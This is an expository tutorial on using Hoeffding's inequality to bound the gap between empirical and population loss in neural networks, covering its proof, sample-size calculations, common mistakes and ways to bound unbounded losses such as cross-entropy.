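# Hoeffding sample-size bounds for the gap between empirical and population loss in neural networks

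## What a sample-size guarantee says

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of many independent, bounded random quantities is far from its expected value. People who work with neural networks use it to estimate how far a network's error rate on a finite set of examples may be from its error rate on unseen examples. A sample-size guarantee relates the number of examples to collect, the allowed gap between the measured and true error rates, and the maximum probability of exceeding that gap.

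Picture a network that sorts photographs into "cat" and "not cat", and a person who holds a set of photographs with correct labels.

### The quantities involved

The photographs come from a source such as the uploads to a phone app. The data distribution D is the probability law that governs which photographs turn up and with which labels. Nobody can write D down for real photographs, but the person has a sample of n labelled examples, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x is a photograph and y its label. The examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when they all come from the same D and none carries information about the others. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) illustrates this with the electorate, where repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random from everyone eligible gives an i.i.d. sample.

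A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the correct label. For example, the zero–one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The loss range B is the largest possible loss on one example minus the smallest, so B = 1 for the zero–one loss and B = 2 for a loss that runs from −1 to 1.

Write h for the network and ℓ for the loss. The empirical loss is the average over the sample,

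L_n(h) = (1/n) · [ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)],

and the population loss L(h) is the expected loss on a new example from D. If the network mislabels 80 photographs out of 1,000, its empirical zero–one loss is 0.08. Its population loss is the probability that it mislabels the next photograph to come in. Anyone with the photographs on disk can compute the empirical loss, whereas the population loss stays out of reach because D is unknown.

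The generalization gap is the difference L(h) − L_n(h), which is positive when the network's loss is lower on the sample than on the population. Hardt and Recht keep the sign, while Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes the absolute value, so a reader comparing two published bounds should check which gap each one limits. A small gap doesn't mean that the network is good. Hardt and Recht point out that a predictor that gives the same answer for every input generalizes perfectly well and is almost always useless. For example, a program that answers "not cat" to everything has a high population loss, and its loss on the sample will be close to that.

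The user chooses two more numbers. The tolerance ε is the largest difference between empirical and population loss that the user will accept. The failure probability δ is the chance, over the draw of the sample, that the guarantee is false.

### The inequality

For a network h that somebody fixed before drawing the sample, and n independent examples from D with loss range B,

P( |L_n(h) − L(h)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/B²).

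Wassily Hoeffding published the result in 1963 in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved on that paper's inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted some missing factors into two of them. People still quote the original form for everyday use.

The probability that the sample average differs from the population average by ε or more is at most twice an exponential term that shrinks as the sample grows.

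The P on the left is a probability over random draws of n photographs from D, before anyone has looked at them. The event inside the brackets is the failure, where the empirical loss is at least ε above or below the population loss.

The bound has a factor of 2 in front of the exponential because the empirical loss can be either too high or too low. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* uses a single exponential to bound the chance that the sum is too high, then doubles it to cover the other tail. The 2 is unnecessary if the only concern is that the sample made the network look better than it is.

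The exponent is linear in n, so each extra batch of a given size multiplies the bound by the same factor below 1. It is quadratic in the tolerance ε, so halving ε requires four times as many samples to keep the same bound. The exponent also has B² in its denominator, so only the ratio ε/B matters. A tolerance of 0.05 on a loss between 0 and 1 therefore requires as many samples as a tolerance of 5 on a loss between 0 and 100.

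*Full error analysis for the training of deep neural networks* (2019) gives the general version of the bound, in which each of the n quantities may have its own interval [aᵢ, bᵢ] and the exponent is −2ε²n² divided by the sum of the squares (bᵢ − aᵢ)². When all the intervals have width B, that sum is nB² and one factor of n cancels, leaving the form above. Mistakes with B are common. It is the full distance from the bottom of the interval to the top, so a user who describes a loss as "within ±1" and sets B = 1 instead of 2 makes the exponent four times too large.

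The right-hand side has no term for the number of weights in the network, its depth, the size of the photographs or the shape of D. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) states a closely related bound for test sets that holds for all distributions and all classifiers. A network with ten weights needs the same number of photographs as one with ten billion, provided each network was fixed before the photographs were drawn. Because the bound is this general, it is no tighter in easy cases, and it doesn't explain why a network does well. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) makes the second criticism, that such a bound accounts for a network's good performance on unseen data only by its good performance on held-out data.

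### What is random and what is fixed

Only the sample is random. The network's weights, the distribution D, the loss and the labeling rule stay fixed across hypothetical repeated draws of the sample. Langford states that all the randomness in his results comes from the draw of the data and that the results have the form of classical confidence intervals.

So δ limits how often the procedure fails over repeated samples. Suppose a guarantee has ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.02. If many people each drew their own n photographs and tested the same network, in the long run at most 2 in every 100 would find an empirical loss that differs from the population loss by 0.05 or more. Someone who finds an empirical loss of 0.08 concludes that the population loss lies between 0.03 and 0.13. That conclusion is either right or wrong, and the inequality gives no way to tell from the sample which it is. Seldin (2025),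 in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this kind of luck with archers, whose trial shots can be better or worse than their usual standard.

In Nagarajan's picture, a sample is bad for a given network if the network's empirical loss on it is too far from the population loss. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the total probability of the bad samples but does not identify them. The bad samples differ from network to network, so a network trained on the sample needs a different argument.

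People use the word "target" for three different things. The target function is the fixed rule that gives the correct label for each input, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Some writers also call h, the network under assessment, the target. The target accuracy is the tolerance ε, which the user picks before seeing the sample. The word is most confusing in theoretical set-ups where the labelling rule is itself a neural network, because "a fixed target network" could then mean either the labelling rule or h. In the inequality, the labelling rule and h are both fixed and are usually different functions, and the zero–one population loss is the probability that they disagree on a new photograph.

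The inequality does not require a target function. Langford notes that a distribution over pairs (x, y) is more general than a rule that computes y from x, since it also covers noisy problems in which the same input can have different labels. The inequality still holds if two careful people label the same blurred photograph differently, but the population loss then includes errors that no network could avoid.

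### Four conditions to check

1. The loss is bounded, and the user knows B. The zero–one loss passes at once. The loss that most classifiers minimise in training does not: it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, name this unboundedness as one source of trouble for bounds on language models. Nor can the user read B off the data. The largest loss in the sample is only the largest so far, and B has to cover every example that D could produce.

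2. The examples are independent. Lecture slides from Columbia University give the extreme violation, a single example copied n times. The count n goes up and the information does not. Milder versions are easy to miss in a folder of photographs: ten shots of one cat in one burst, or frames from one video. Langford, whose own example is a forecast of rain, concedes that days are not perfectly independent, though he thinks the assumption a reasonable approximation for days that lie well apart.

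3. Somebody fixed the network before drawing the sample. "Fixed" does not mean "untrained". The network may have trained on millions of other photographs, so long as the ones in the average played no part in choosing it. *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) applies the inequality in this order, first the model and then an independent draw of the dataset, to put a lower limit on accuracy. The usual way to arrange it is to split the data into a training part and a test part, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns. Zhao puts the contrast sharply: a learning algorithm chooses its classifier after seeing the sample, and the same data then serve both to fit the model and to estimate its error.

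4. The network will meet the same distribution in use. This condition has a different standing, because the inequality remains true without it. If the sample came from D, then L_n(h) is close to the population loss under D. But if the app opens in a country where people keep other breeds and own other cameras, the population loss under D is no longer the number anybody cares about. Hardt and Recht warn that populations change over time and that even defining the right one is often hard; they invite the reader to try taking a random sample of spoken English sentences.

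A user can check two of these conditions from documents. The formula for the loss shows whether it is bounded, and a record of how the network was produced shows whether the sample influenced it. Independence and a stable distribution depend on how the data reached the user, and no calculation on the sample can fully establish them. Langford calls independent draws from D the only unverifiable assumption in his model and says the strength of every result depends on it. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, states that real data do not satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, but adopts it anyway, arguing that much of the analysis carries over to more practical settings. That is a fair reason to study the theory but a weaker one for printing a failure probability of 0.02 next to a product. Anyone who prints one should be able to explain how the photographs were collected.

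### Vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous when it is no better than what is true without any data. For example, an upper bound of 140% on a network's error rate is correct but useless, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. A stricter standard requires the bound to be better than chance. A coin toss gets "cat" or "not cat" wrong half the time, so an upper bound of 60% does not show that the network does better than guessing.

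Hoeffding's inequality can be vacuous. With ten photographs, a tolerance of 0.05 and the zero–one loss, its upper bound on the probability is about 1.9, but no probability exceeds 1. Using more photographs fixes this. Vacuous bounds are harder to fix for networks judged on their own training data. Nagarajan cites the classical type, in which the gap is at most of the order of √(p/n) for a network with p weights. Once p reaches n, as it does in most deep networks, the bound adds nothing to the fact that the gap cannot exceed 1.

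A vacuous bound is not evidence against the network. Madras and colleagues had a language model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, label online comments as hate speech or not, and computed upper limits on the error rates of different prompts, using a bound that accounts for a search over many candidates. The hand-written prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" erred on 14.5% of the test comments, while one version of the bound put its error rate at no more than 197.7%. For "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" the limit was 88.2%, which is below 100% but above the 50% expected from random guessing. For "Is this hate speech?" the limit was 46.8%, about four times the test error of 11.2%.

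## Computing the sample size for one fixed network

If the network is fixed before the sample is drawn, Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size directly, with no correction for a search over candidates. Its short proof shows which step fails when a condition does not hold and where the bound is looser than necessary.

### The proof

Xᵢ denotes the loss of the network h on example i. Because h is fixed, the Xᵢ are independent, each has expected value L(h), and each lies in an interval of width B. The differences Zᵢ = Xᵢ − L(h) therefore have expected value zero and lie in an interval of the same width. The empirical loss exceeds L(h) by at least ε exactly when Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nε.

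Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can be large. If W is never negative and c is positive, then P(W ≥ c) ≤ E[W]/c, where E[W] is the expected value of W. The reason is that the cases with W ≥ c already contribute at least c · P(W ≥ c) to E[W]. For a loss that is never negative, Markov's inequality applied to the empirical loss itself gives only L(h)/(L(h) + ε), which doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The proof therefore applies it to an exponential. For any positive number λ, the sum is at least nε exactly when exp(λ · sum) is at least exp(λnε), so

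P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₙ))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values. The last factor therefore becomes E[exp(λZ₁)] · … · E[exp(λZₙ)]. This step needs independence. If the sample were one photograph copied n times, the factor would be E[exp(nλZ₁)] instead.

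Each factor now needs a limit of its own, which Hoeffding's lemma supplies: if Z has expected value zero and lies in an interval of width B, then

E[exp(λZ)] ≤ exp(λ²B²/8).

To prove the lemma, let ψ(λ) = ln E[exp(λZ)], so ψ(0) = 0. The first derivative, ψ′(λ) = E[Z exp(λZ)] / E[exp(λZ)], is the average of Z with weights proportional to exp(λZ), so ψ′(0) = E[Z] = 0. The second derivative, ψ″(λ), is the variance of Z under the same weights. Z is always within B/2 of the midpoint of its interval, so this variance is at most B²/4 for every λ. By Taylor's theorem, ψ(λ) = λ²ψ″(s)/2 for some s between 0 and λ, which is at most λ²B²/8.

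Putting the pieces together,

P(Z₁ + … + Zₙ ≥ nε) ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²B²/8).

This bound holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the value that minimizes the right-hand side. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives λ = 4ε/B², and the exponent becomes −4nε²/B² + 2nε²/B² = −2nε²/B². Repeating the argument with −Zᵢ in place of Zᵢ gives the same bound on the probability that the empirical loss is too low. Adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in the two-sided inequality.

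The bound is loose partly because Hoeffding's lemma replaces the variance of the loss with its largest possible value, B²/4. The zero–one loss has that variance only when the error rate is one half, so a network with a low error rate needs fewer examples than the formula gives.

### Solving for the sample size

The guarantee holds with failure probability δ if 2 exp(−2nε²/B²) ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

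n ≥ B² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ln is the natural logarithm and n rounds up to a whole number. A wider loss costs examples quickly, since a range of 10 in place of 1 multiplies n by 100.

Suppose the person with the cat photographs wants to know the network's error rate to within one percentage point, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. Then B = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm of 2/0.05 = 40 is about 3.689, twice the squared tolerance is 0.0002, and the quotient rounds up to 18,445 photographs. The same calculation for other choices, all two-sided and with B = 1, gives these sample sizes:

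| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 265 | 726 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 1,060 | 2,902 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 26,492 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 | 7,254,329 |

The required sample size n depends much more strongly on the tolerance than on the allowed failure probability δ. Cutting δ from one in twenty to one in a million, a 50,000-fold reduction, raises n by a factor of less than four. At a tolerance of 0.01, each further tenfold cut in δ adds about 11,500 photographs. Making the tolerance ten times smaller multiplies n by 100. Someone with a fixed labelling budget will therefore usually do better to keep δ small and accept a wider tolerance.

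The one-sided inequality, which covers only samples that flatter the network, has ln(1/δ) in place of ln(2/δ), and the 18,445 photographs become 14,979.

The central limit theorem gives a smaller sample size than Hoeffding's inequality, but it relies on an approximation. The average of n independent losses with variance σ² is approximately normal with variance σ²/n. A normal variable stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, and the zero–one loss has a variance of at most 1/4. Requiring 1.96 · √(1/(4n)) ≤ 0.01 therefore gives about 9,600 photographs, roughly half of Hoeffding's number. *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Sutherland, 2025) notes that a limit theorem of this kind guarantees nothing for a particular finite sample, since the approximation may become good only at large n. Hoeffding's inequality holds at every n. The relative difference between the two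 sample sizes shrinks as δ does: at δ of one in a million, the normal approximation gives about 59,800 photographs against Hoeffding's 72,544. The approximation is good enough for an error bar on a chart, but not by itself for a guarantee with a stated δ.

### The test-set bound

Often the sample already exists, and the question is what it can support. Solving the same inequality for the tolerance gives

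ε = B √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 test images, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is about 0.0136. A network that mislabels 300 of those images has an empirical loss of 0.03, so its population loss is between 0.0164 and 0.0436, with a failure probability of 5%. With 1,000 images, the tolerance is 0.043, and a network that mislabels 80 of them has an interval from 0.037 to 0.123. The one-sided bound for 10,000 images adds 0.0122 to the empirical loss, so the network with 300 errors has a population loss of at most about 0.0422, again with a failure probability of 5%.

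A trained network counts as fixed here because the test photographs are independent of everything that went into training. We can therefore hold the trained network fixed and treat only the test sample as random. The chance of a misleading test sample is at most δ for every network that training could produce, so it is at most δ overall. *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) uses this argument in a proof. The network's parameters are set before the fresh labelled examples arrive, and, conditional on everything that happened earlier, the losses on those examples are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The one-sided inequality then gives an upper limit on the population loss. The proof combines this limit with a separate probabilistic statement by a union bound, which doesn't require the two to be independent.

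The formula does not depend on the size of the training set, so a larger training set does not require a larger test set. Someone who holds out a tenth of a million labelled photographs uses 100,000 for testing, when 18,445 would be enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point. This assumes a single network evaluated once on the test set, so it does not cover choosing the best of several models by their test results.

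### A reference network inside a proof

Hoeffding's formula is also valid on the training set for a network that doesn't depend on the sample, though not for the trained network, ĥ. Proofs about learning often compare ĥ with such a network, h*, usually the one with the lowest population loss among all those the training method could have produced. Nobody knows which network h* is, but it is fixed because the data distribution determines it.

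The quantity of interest is the excess loss, L(ĥ) − L(h*), which measures how much worse the trained network is than the reference on new examples. Adding and subtracting the two empirical losses splits it into three parts:

L(ĥ) − L(h*) = [L(ĥ) − L_n(ĥ)] + [L_n(ĥ) − L_n(h*)] + [L_n(h*) − L(h*)].

The middle bracket compares two losses on the same sample. If training found the network with the lowest empirical loss, the bracket is zero or negative, and the proof can drop it. Sutherland's lecture notes do this and keep the other two. The last bracket concerns only h*, and its losses on the training examples are independent because h* did not come from those examples. The one-sided inequality therefore gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

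L_n(h*) − L(h*) ≤ B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 50,000 training examples, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, this bracket is at most 0.0055, however many weights the networks have. The first bracket is the generalization gap of the trained network, and Sutherland warns against bounding it the same way. The trained network ĥ depends on the whole sample, so its losses on the sample's examples are not independent. Most of the difficulty in learning theory lies in bounding this gap, which requires a different tool.

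A recent proof about deep networks has the same structure. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, study fully connected networks, in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. They limit the gap of every network f at once by a quantity of the form

pen(f) = C √( (d(f) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a constant and d(f) measures the complexity of that particular network. They then consider training that minimises L_n(f) + pen(f), so that the limit itself serves as a penalty on complex networks. Let f* be the network with the lowest population loss. For a loss between 0 and 1 the argument runs, in outline,

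L(ĥ) ≤ L_n(ĥ) + pen(ĥ) ≤ L_n(f*) + pen(f*) ≤ L(f*) + pen(f*) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The first inequality is the general bound on the gap, applied to the trained network. The second holds because training minimised the penalised loss, so f* cannot have a lower penalised loss. The third is Hoeffding's inequality for the fixed network f*. Without it, the bound would depend on L_n(f*), which varies with the sample, and would not compare the trained network with the best achievable population loss. The first and third inequalities each fail with probability at most δ, so all three hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

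The result is attractive because the penalty on the right-hand side is the penalty for f*. If some network with low population loss is also simple, the trained network's loss is close to that network's loss, even when the trained network is complicated. Hoeffding's inequality contributes the small last term, and the strength of the theorem depends on pen(f*). In Li and Xu's unconditional theorem, that penalty depends partly on the unknown data distribution. Computing it from the training sample alone requires a further condition on the network's learned features, and they leave verifying that condition as an open problem.

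The reference need not be the best predictor. In *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) study kernel predictors, a simpler family than neural networks, that must keep several losses below set limits while minimising another. Their reference is a predictor that satisfies every constraint on the population with margin ξ. They need it to satisfy the constraints on the sample too, and for losses between −M and M they find that n ≥ (8M²/ξ²) ln(m/δ) examples suffice, where m is the number of constraints. The general one-sided formula gives the same bound when the loss range is B = 2M and the tolerance is ξ/2, which leaves half the margin intact. A union bound over the constraints turns 1/δ into m/δ.

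Some proofs construct the reference network by hand. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer network that learns a target function depending on only a few hidden directions of the input. Training fits the inner layer first, then the outer layer. The proof builds an ideal set of parameters with a small empirical error and uses it to bound the population loss of the trained network. Because the loss is convex in the network's output, training the outer layer brings the empirical loss close to its minimum, which is no higher than the empirical loss of the ideal outer weights. If those ideal weights are built on inner features learned from the same sample, they aren't fixed in Hoeffding's sense, and the formula applies only if fresh examples are available for the comparison.

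A proof can also avoid using a reference network. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) shows that training a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their input, one layer at a time classifies every training example correctly with a margin. Because the trained network makes no errors on the sample, the proof doesn't need to compare it with a better one. The rest of the proof bounds the gap between empirical and population loss by counting the trained parameters.

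### Why the cost cannot fall below order 1/ε²

A sharper proof could reduce the 18,445. For error rates near one half, though, no proof can remove the dependence on 1/ε².

Suppose the network's true error rate is exactly one half. The number of errors in n photographs then follows the same law as the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. For the empirical loss to land less than ε from one half, the number of errors has to be one of at most 2εn + 1 whole numbers around n/2. The most likely of these has a probability of at most √(2/(πn)), a standard estimate of the central binomial coefficient. The chance of landing within the tolerance is therefore at most

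(2εn + 1) · √( 2/(πn) ),

which is about 1.6 · ε√n for large n. When n is much smaller than 1/ε², this is much smaller than 1, and the sample usually misses.

At ε = 0.01, the empirical loss on 1,000 photographs falls within ε of the population loss at most 53% of the time. With 3,400 photographs, the upper limit is about 94.4%, still below the 95% required for δ = 0.05. The required sample size in this case is therefore between 3,400 and Hoeffding's 18,445, and the normal approximation gives about 9,600. Hoeffding's formula may give a sample size several times larger than necessary here, but its growth with 1/ε² is correct.

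This argument covers only the plain average, but no other method using the same labels can do much better. Take two networks, one with an error rate of ½ − ε and the other with ½ + ε. A method that estimates every error rate to within less than ε can tell them apart, because its estimate will be below one half for the first and above one half for the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two error distributions, which measures how much evidence one photograph provides about which network is which, is only about 8ε². By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, any method with failure probability δ therefore needs at least about ln(1/(4δ))/(8ε²) photographs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 2,000. Like Hoeffding's formula, this bound grows as ln(1/δ)/ε², so for error rates near one half only the constant in Hoeffding's formula can be improved.

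### Common slips

The most common mistake is misreading the loss range B, because many papers use the same letter for half the width. Daniely states Hoeffding's inequality for variables between −B and B, so the full width is 2B and the exponent correctly contains nε²/(2B²). A reader who puts that B into n ≥ B² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where B is the full width, gets a sample four times too small.

The factor-of-4 error also appears in *Generalization Theory and Rademacher Complexity*, lecture notes by Daskalakis, Shady and colleagues (2018). The notes cover functions with values between −H and H and a tolerance of εH. Midway through the calculation, the sample size m moves to the wrong side of the fraction in the exponent, and the notes end with m = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) instead of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε². For H = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the notes' formula gives 18,445 examples, but the guarantee requires 73,778. With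 the smaller sample, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability by about 80% instead of the intended 5%. The notes' conclusion that m grows like ln(1/δ)/ε² is still right, because a constant factor doesn't affect it.

Confusing the one-sided and two-sided versions is a less serious mistake. Someone who uses the one-sided formula to choose a sample of 14,979 photographs and then reports "plus or minus one point" has a failure probability of up to 10% instead of 5%.

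Mistakes with units cause larger errors. The tolerance and the loss must be on the same scale, so one percentage point is ε = 0.01 when errors count as 0 and 1. Entering ε = 1 with B = 1 gives a sample of two photographs. Percentages also work if used throughout, with ε = 1 and B = 100 giving 18,445 again. "Within 1%" can also mean within 1% of the error rate itself. If that rate is 8%, the tolerance is 0.0008, and the formula gives about 2.9 million photographs. The logarithm must be natural, because a base-10 logarithm gives 8,011 instead of 18,445.

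Huan and Yuan (2026), in *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training*, use ε differently, for the size of the step from one layer to the next. They compare a transformer with an idealised version whose depth is continuous. For layer parameters chosen without looking at the sample, they bound the difference between the transformer's empirical loss and the idealised version's population loss by Cε + C√(ln(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of examples. Collecting more data shrinks only the second term. C has no stated value, so the bound gives the rate at which the sampling error falls but not the number of examples to collect.

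## Putting a limit on the loss

The required sample size grows with the square of the loss range B. For the zero–one loss, B is 1 and drops out of the bound. Most training losses have wider ranges, and cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers and language models, has no upper limit.

### The ranges of common losses

Since only the ratio ε/B matters, the sample must grow when the range widens relative to the tolerance. Suppose a network predicts a number and is scored by squared error, and the user clips both the prediction and the label to the interval from −1 to 1, moving anything outside to the nearer end. The two then differ by at most 2, so the squared error is at most 4. With B = 4, the sample must be 16 times as large as for the zero–one loss. If the interval runs from −M to M, the range is 4M² and the sample grows like M⁴, so doubling the interval's width multiplies the sample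 by 16.

| Loss | Range B | Sample for ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero–one | 1 | 18,445 |
| Absolute error, values in [−1, 1] | 2 | 73,778 |
| Squared error, values in [−1, 1] | 4 | 295,111 |
| Huber loss on predicted probabilities | 0.18 | 598 |
| Cross-entropy | no limit | no finite sample |

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) applies it to the gaps between a classifier's predicted probabilities and the correct zeros and ones, and averages over the classes. The loss switches from quadratic to linear at 0.2, which caps it at 0.18. The 598 examples are enough for a tolerance of 0.01, but that tolerance is a much larger share of 0.18 than of 1. The narrow range can also make weak bounds look strong. For two language models that sort Amazon reviews into positive and negative, the paper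 obtains upper limits of 0.059 and 0.152 on this loss. A classifier that gives each label a probability of one half on every review has a loss of 0.2 · 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.08, so the second limit is below the cap but doesn't show that the model does better than guessing.

Cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 9.21 at p = 0.0001 and infinite at p = 0. Unclipped squared error has no upper limit either. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions*, points out that the usual boundedness assumptions exclude even linear regression with Gaussian noise. Even the true regression line's squared errors can be arbitrarily large, because the noise is unbounded.

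### Why an unlimited loss breaks the guarantee

Suppose a network has a loss of 100 on one photograph in 10,000 and 0 on all the others, so its population loss is 0.01. A sample of 5,000 photographs contains none of the high-loss ones with probability 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, and its empirical loss is then 0, which is 0.01 too low. Another 30% of samples contain exactly one, and their empirical loss of 0.02 is 0.01 too high. The remaining 9% are too high by at least 0.03, so every sample of this size is off by at least 0.01.

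A user who knows that the loss never exceeds 100 can still apply Hoeffding's inequality with B = 100, but needs about 184 million photographs for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. In *Distribution-dependent concentration inequalities for tighter generalization bounds*, Wu and Zhang (2017) describe it as a general weakness of the inequality that a large value on a small exceptional set dominates the bound, however rarely it occurs.

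Without a known limit on the loss, Hoeffding's inequality gives no bound. If the rare loss is 1,000,000 instead of 100, the same 61% of samples contain only zeros, but the population loss is now 100. A user who sees 5,000 zeros cannot tell which of these two cases applies, or whether the network never fails. For any n and ε, if the bad photograph has probability 1/(2n) per draw and a loss of 4nε, about 61% of samples miss it, and each of those understates the population loss by 2ε. So no finite n is enough for every distribution when the loss is unlimited.

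With cross-entropy, the population loss can be infinite while the empirical loss is finite. *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning* (Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner, 2019) gives an example with N equally likely outcomes and a predictor that assigns zero probability to one of them and equal probability to the rest. Its population loss is infinite, but a sample much smaller than N will probably miss the zero-probability outcome and give a finite empirical loss. With N = 50,257 (the number of tokens, or word pieces, that the language model GPT-2 can produce) and 5,000 draws, about 90% of samples miss it. On those samples the predictor has a slightly lower loss than the true distribution, since ln 50,256 is less than ln 50,257. If the predictor instead gives that outcome a tiny positive probability, the gap is finite but can be made as large as one likes.

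### A limit for one particular network

Hoeffding's inequality only requires the loss to be bounded for the network being tested, which may be true even if the loss is unbounded in general. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) assumes that each individual predictor has a bounded loss, typically because the inputs are bounded, and then applies Hoeffding's inequality.

Classifiers usually compute a score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If all C scores lie between −R and R, the correct class gets a probability of at least 1/(1 + (C − 1)e^(2R)), so the cross-entropy is at most ln(1 + (C − 1)e^(2R)). For ten classes and R = 10, this bound is about 22.2, and the required sample is about 493 times as large as for the zero–one loss.

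The hard part is proving a value for R, because inputs outside the sample may produce larger scores than any in it. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) note that a limit exists for a language model because it accepts only finitely many inputs, but that this limit grows exponentially with the number of layers and is far too large to use. Clipping the scores before the softmax avoids the need for a proof but changes the network.

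### Clamping the probabilities

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum predicted probability. *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) replaces any probability below a chosen value p_min with p_min, so the cross-entropy lies between 0 and ln(1/p_min). An older method, which *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (2018) credits to David McAllester, caps the loss at a threshold L_max. For cross-entropy, the two methods are identical when L_max = ln(1/p_min).

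With p_min = 0.0001 the range is 9.21, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires about 1.56 million examples. Many authors then divide the clamped loss by 9.21 so that it lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't reduce the number of examples needed for a given tolerance on the original loss, because a tolerance of 0.01 on the rescaled loss is 0.092 on the original scale.

The main drawback is that the guarantee now applies to the clamped loss instead of the true loss. The clamped loss is never larger than the true loss, so an upper limit on its population average is not necessarily an upper limit on the true average. In the example of the rare photograph, clamping reduces the loss on that photograph from 100 to 9.21 and the population loss from 0.01 to about 0.0009. If the rare loss is 1,000,000, the clamped population loss is still about 0.0009, while the true one is 100.

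Bounding the unclamped population loss requires some knowledge of the tail. Let M be the expected value of the squared loss and τ the clamping threshold. Since ℓ − τ is never more than ℓ²/(4τ), clamping lowers the population loss by at most M/(4τ). In the example with a rare loss of 100, M = 1, so a threshold of 9.21 lowers it by at most 0.027, and the actual reduction is 0.009.

Clamped probabilities also no longer add up to 1. With 50,257 tokens and a floor of 0.0001, the floors alone can add up to about 5, and a model that gives every token equal probability is scored as if that probability were 0.0001 instead of 0.00002. Bazinet and colleagues avoid this by setting the floor to α/C, where C is the number of classes, so the floors add up to α.

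It is often better to train with one loss and certify another. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) uses cross-entropy with a floor of 0.0001 only to select networks, then computes its guarantee for the zero–one loss, where B = 1. Anyone who mainly cares about the error rate can do the same.

### Mixing in a uniform distribution

A language model predicts the next token, and its users usually care about the probabilities themselves. Lotfi and colleagues needed a bounded loss for their certificates for such models, and obtained it by changing the predictor. They mix the model's probability p for each token with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary of V tokens:

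p′ = (1 − α)p + α/V,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. They call this prediction smoothing.

The range follows directly. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p′ lies between α/V and 1 − α + α/V. The loss in bits is −log₂ p′, so it is at most log₂(V/α) and at least −log₂(1 − α + α/V). The difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest values of p′:

B = log₂( (1 − α + α/V) / (α/V) ) = log₂( 1 + (1 − α)V/α ).

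For V = 50,257 and α = 0.1, the loss ranges from 0.15 to 18.94 bits, so B is about 18.8 bits. Its square is about 353, so a tolerance of 0.01 bits requires 353 times as many examples as for the zero–one loss, or 6.5 million. A tolerance of 0.1 bits requires about 65,000. Lotfi and colleagues count whole documents as examples because the tokens within a document depend on each other. A document's loss is the average over its tokens, so it stays within the same range.

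These figures depend on the unit. In natural-logarithm units, or nats, the same range is 13.0 and the factor is 170 instead of 353. The same guarantee still requires as many samples, because a tolerance of 0.01 nats is wider than one of 0.01 bits.

Smoothing has two advantages over clamping. The smoothed probabilities add up to 1, so the guarantee describes a model that somebody could deploy. Smoothing also keeps the tokens' probabilities in the same order, so the most likely token and the zero–one loss do not change. But the guarantee does not cover the original model. If that model gives probability zero to a token that occurs, its population loss is infinite, while the smoothed model's loss on that token is at most 18.94 bits.

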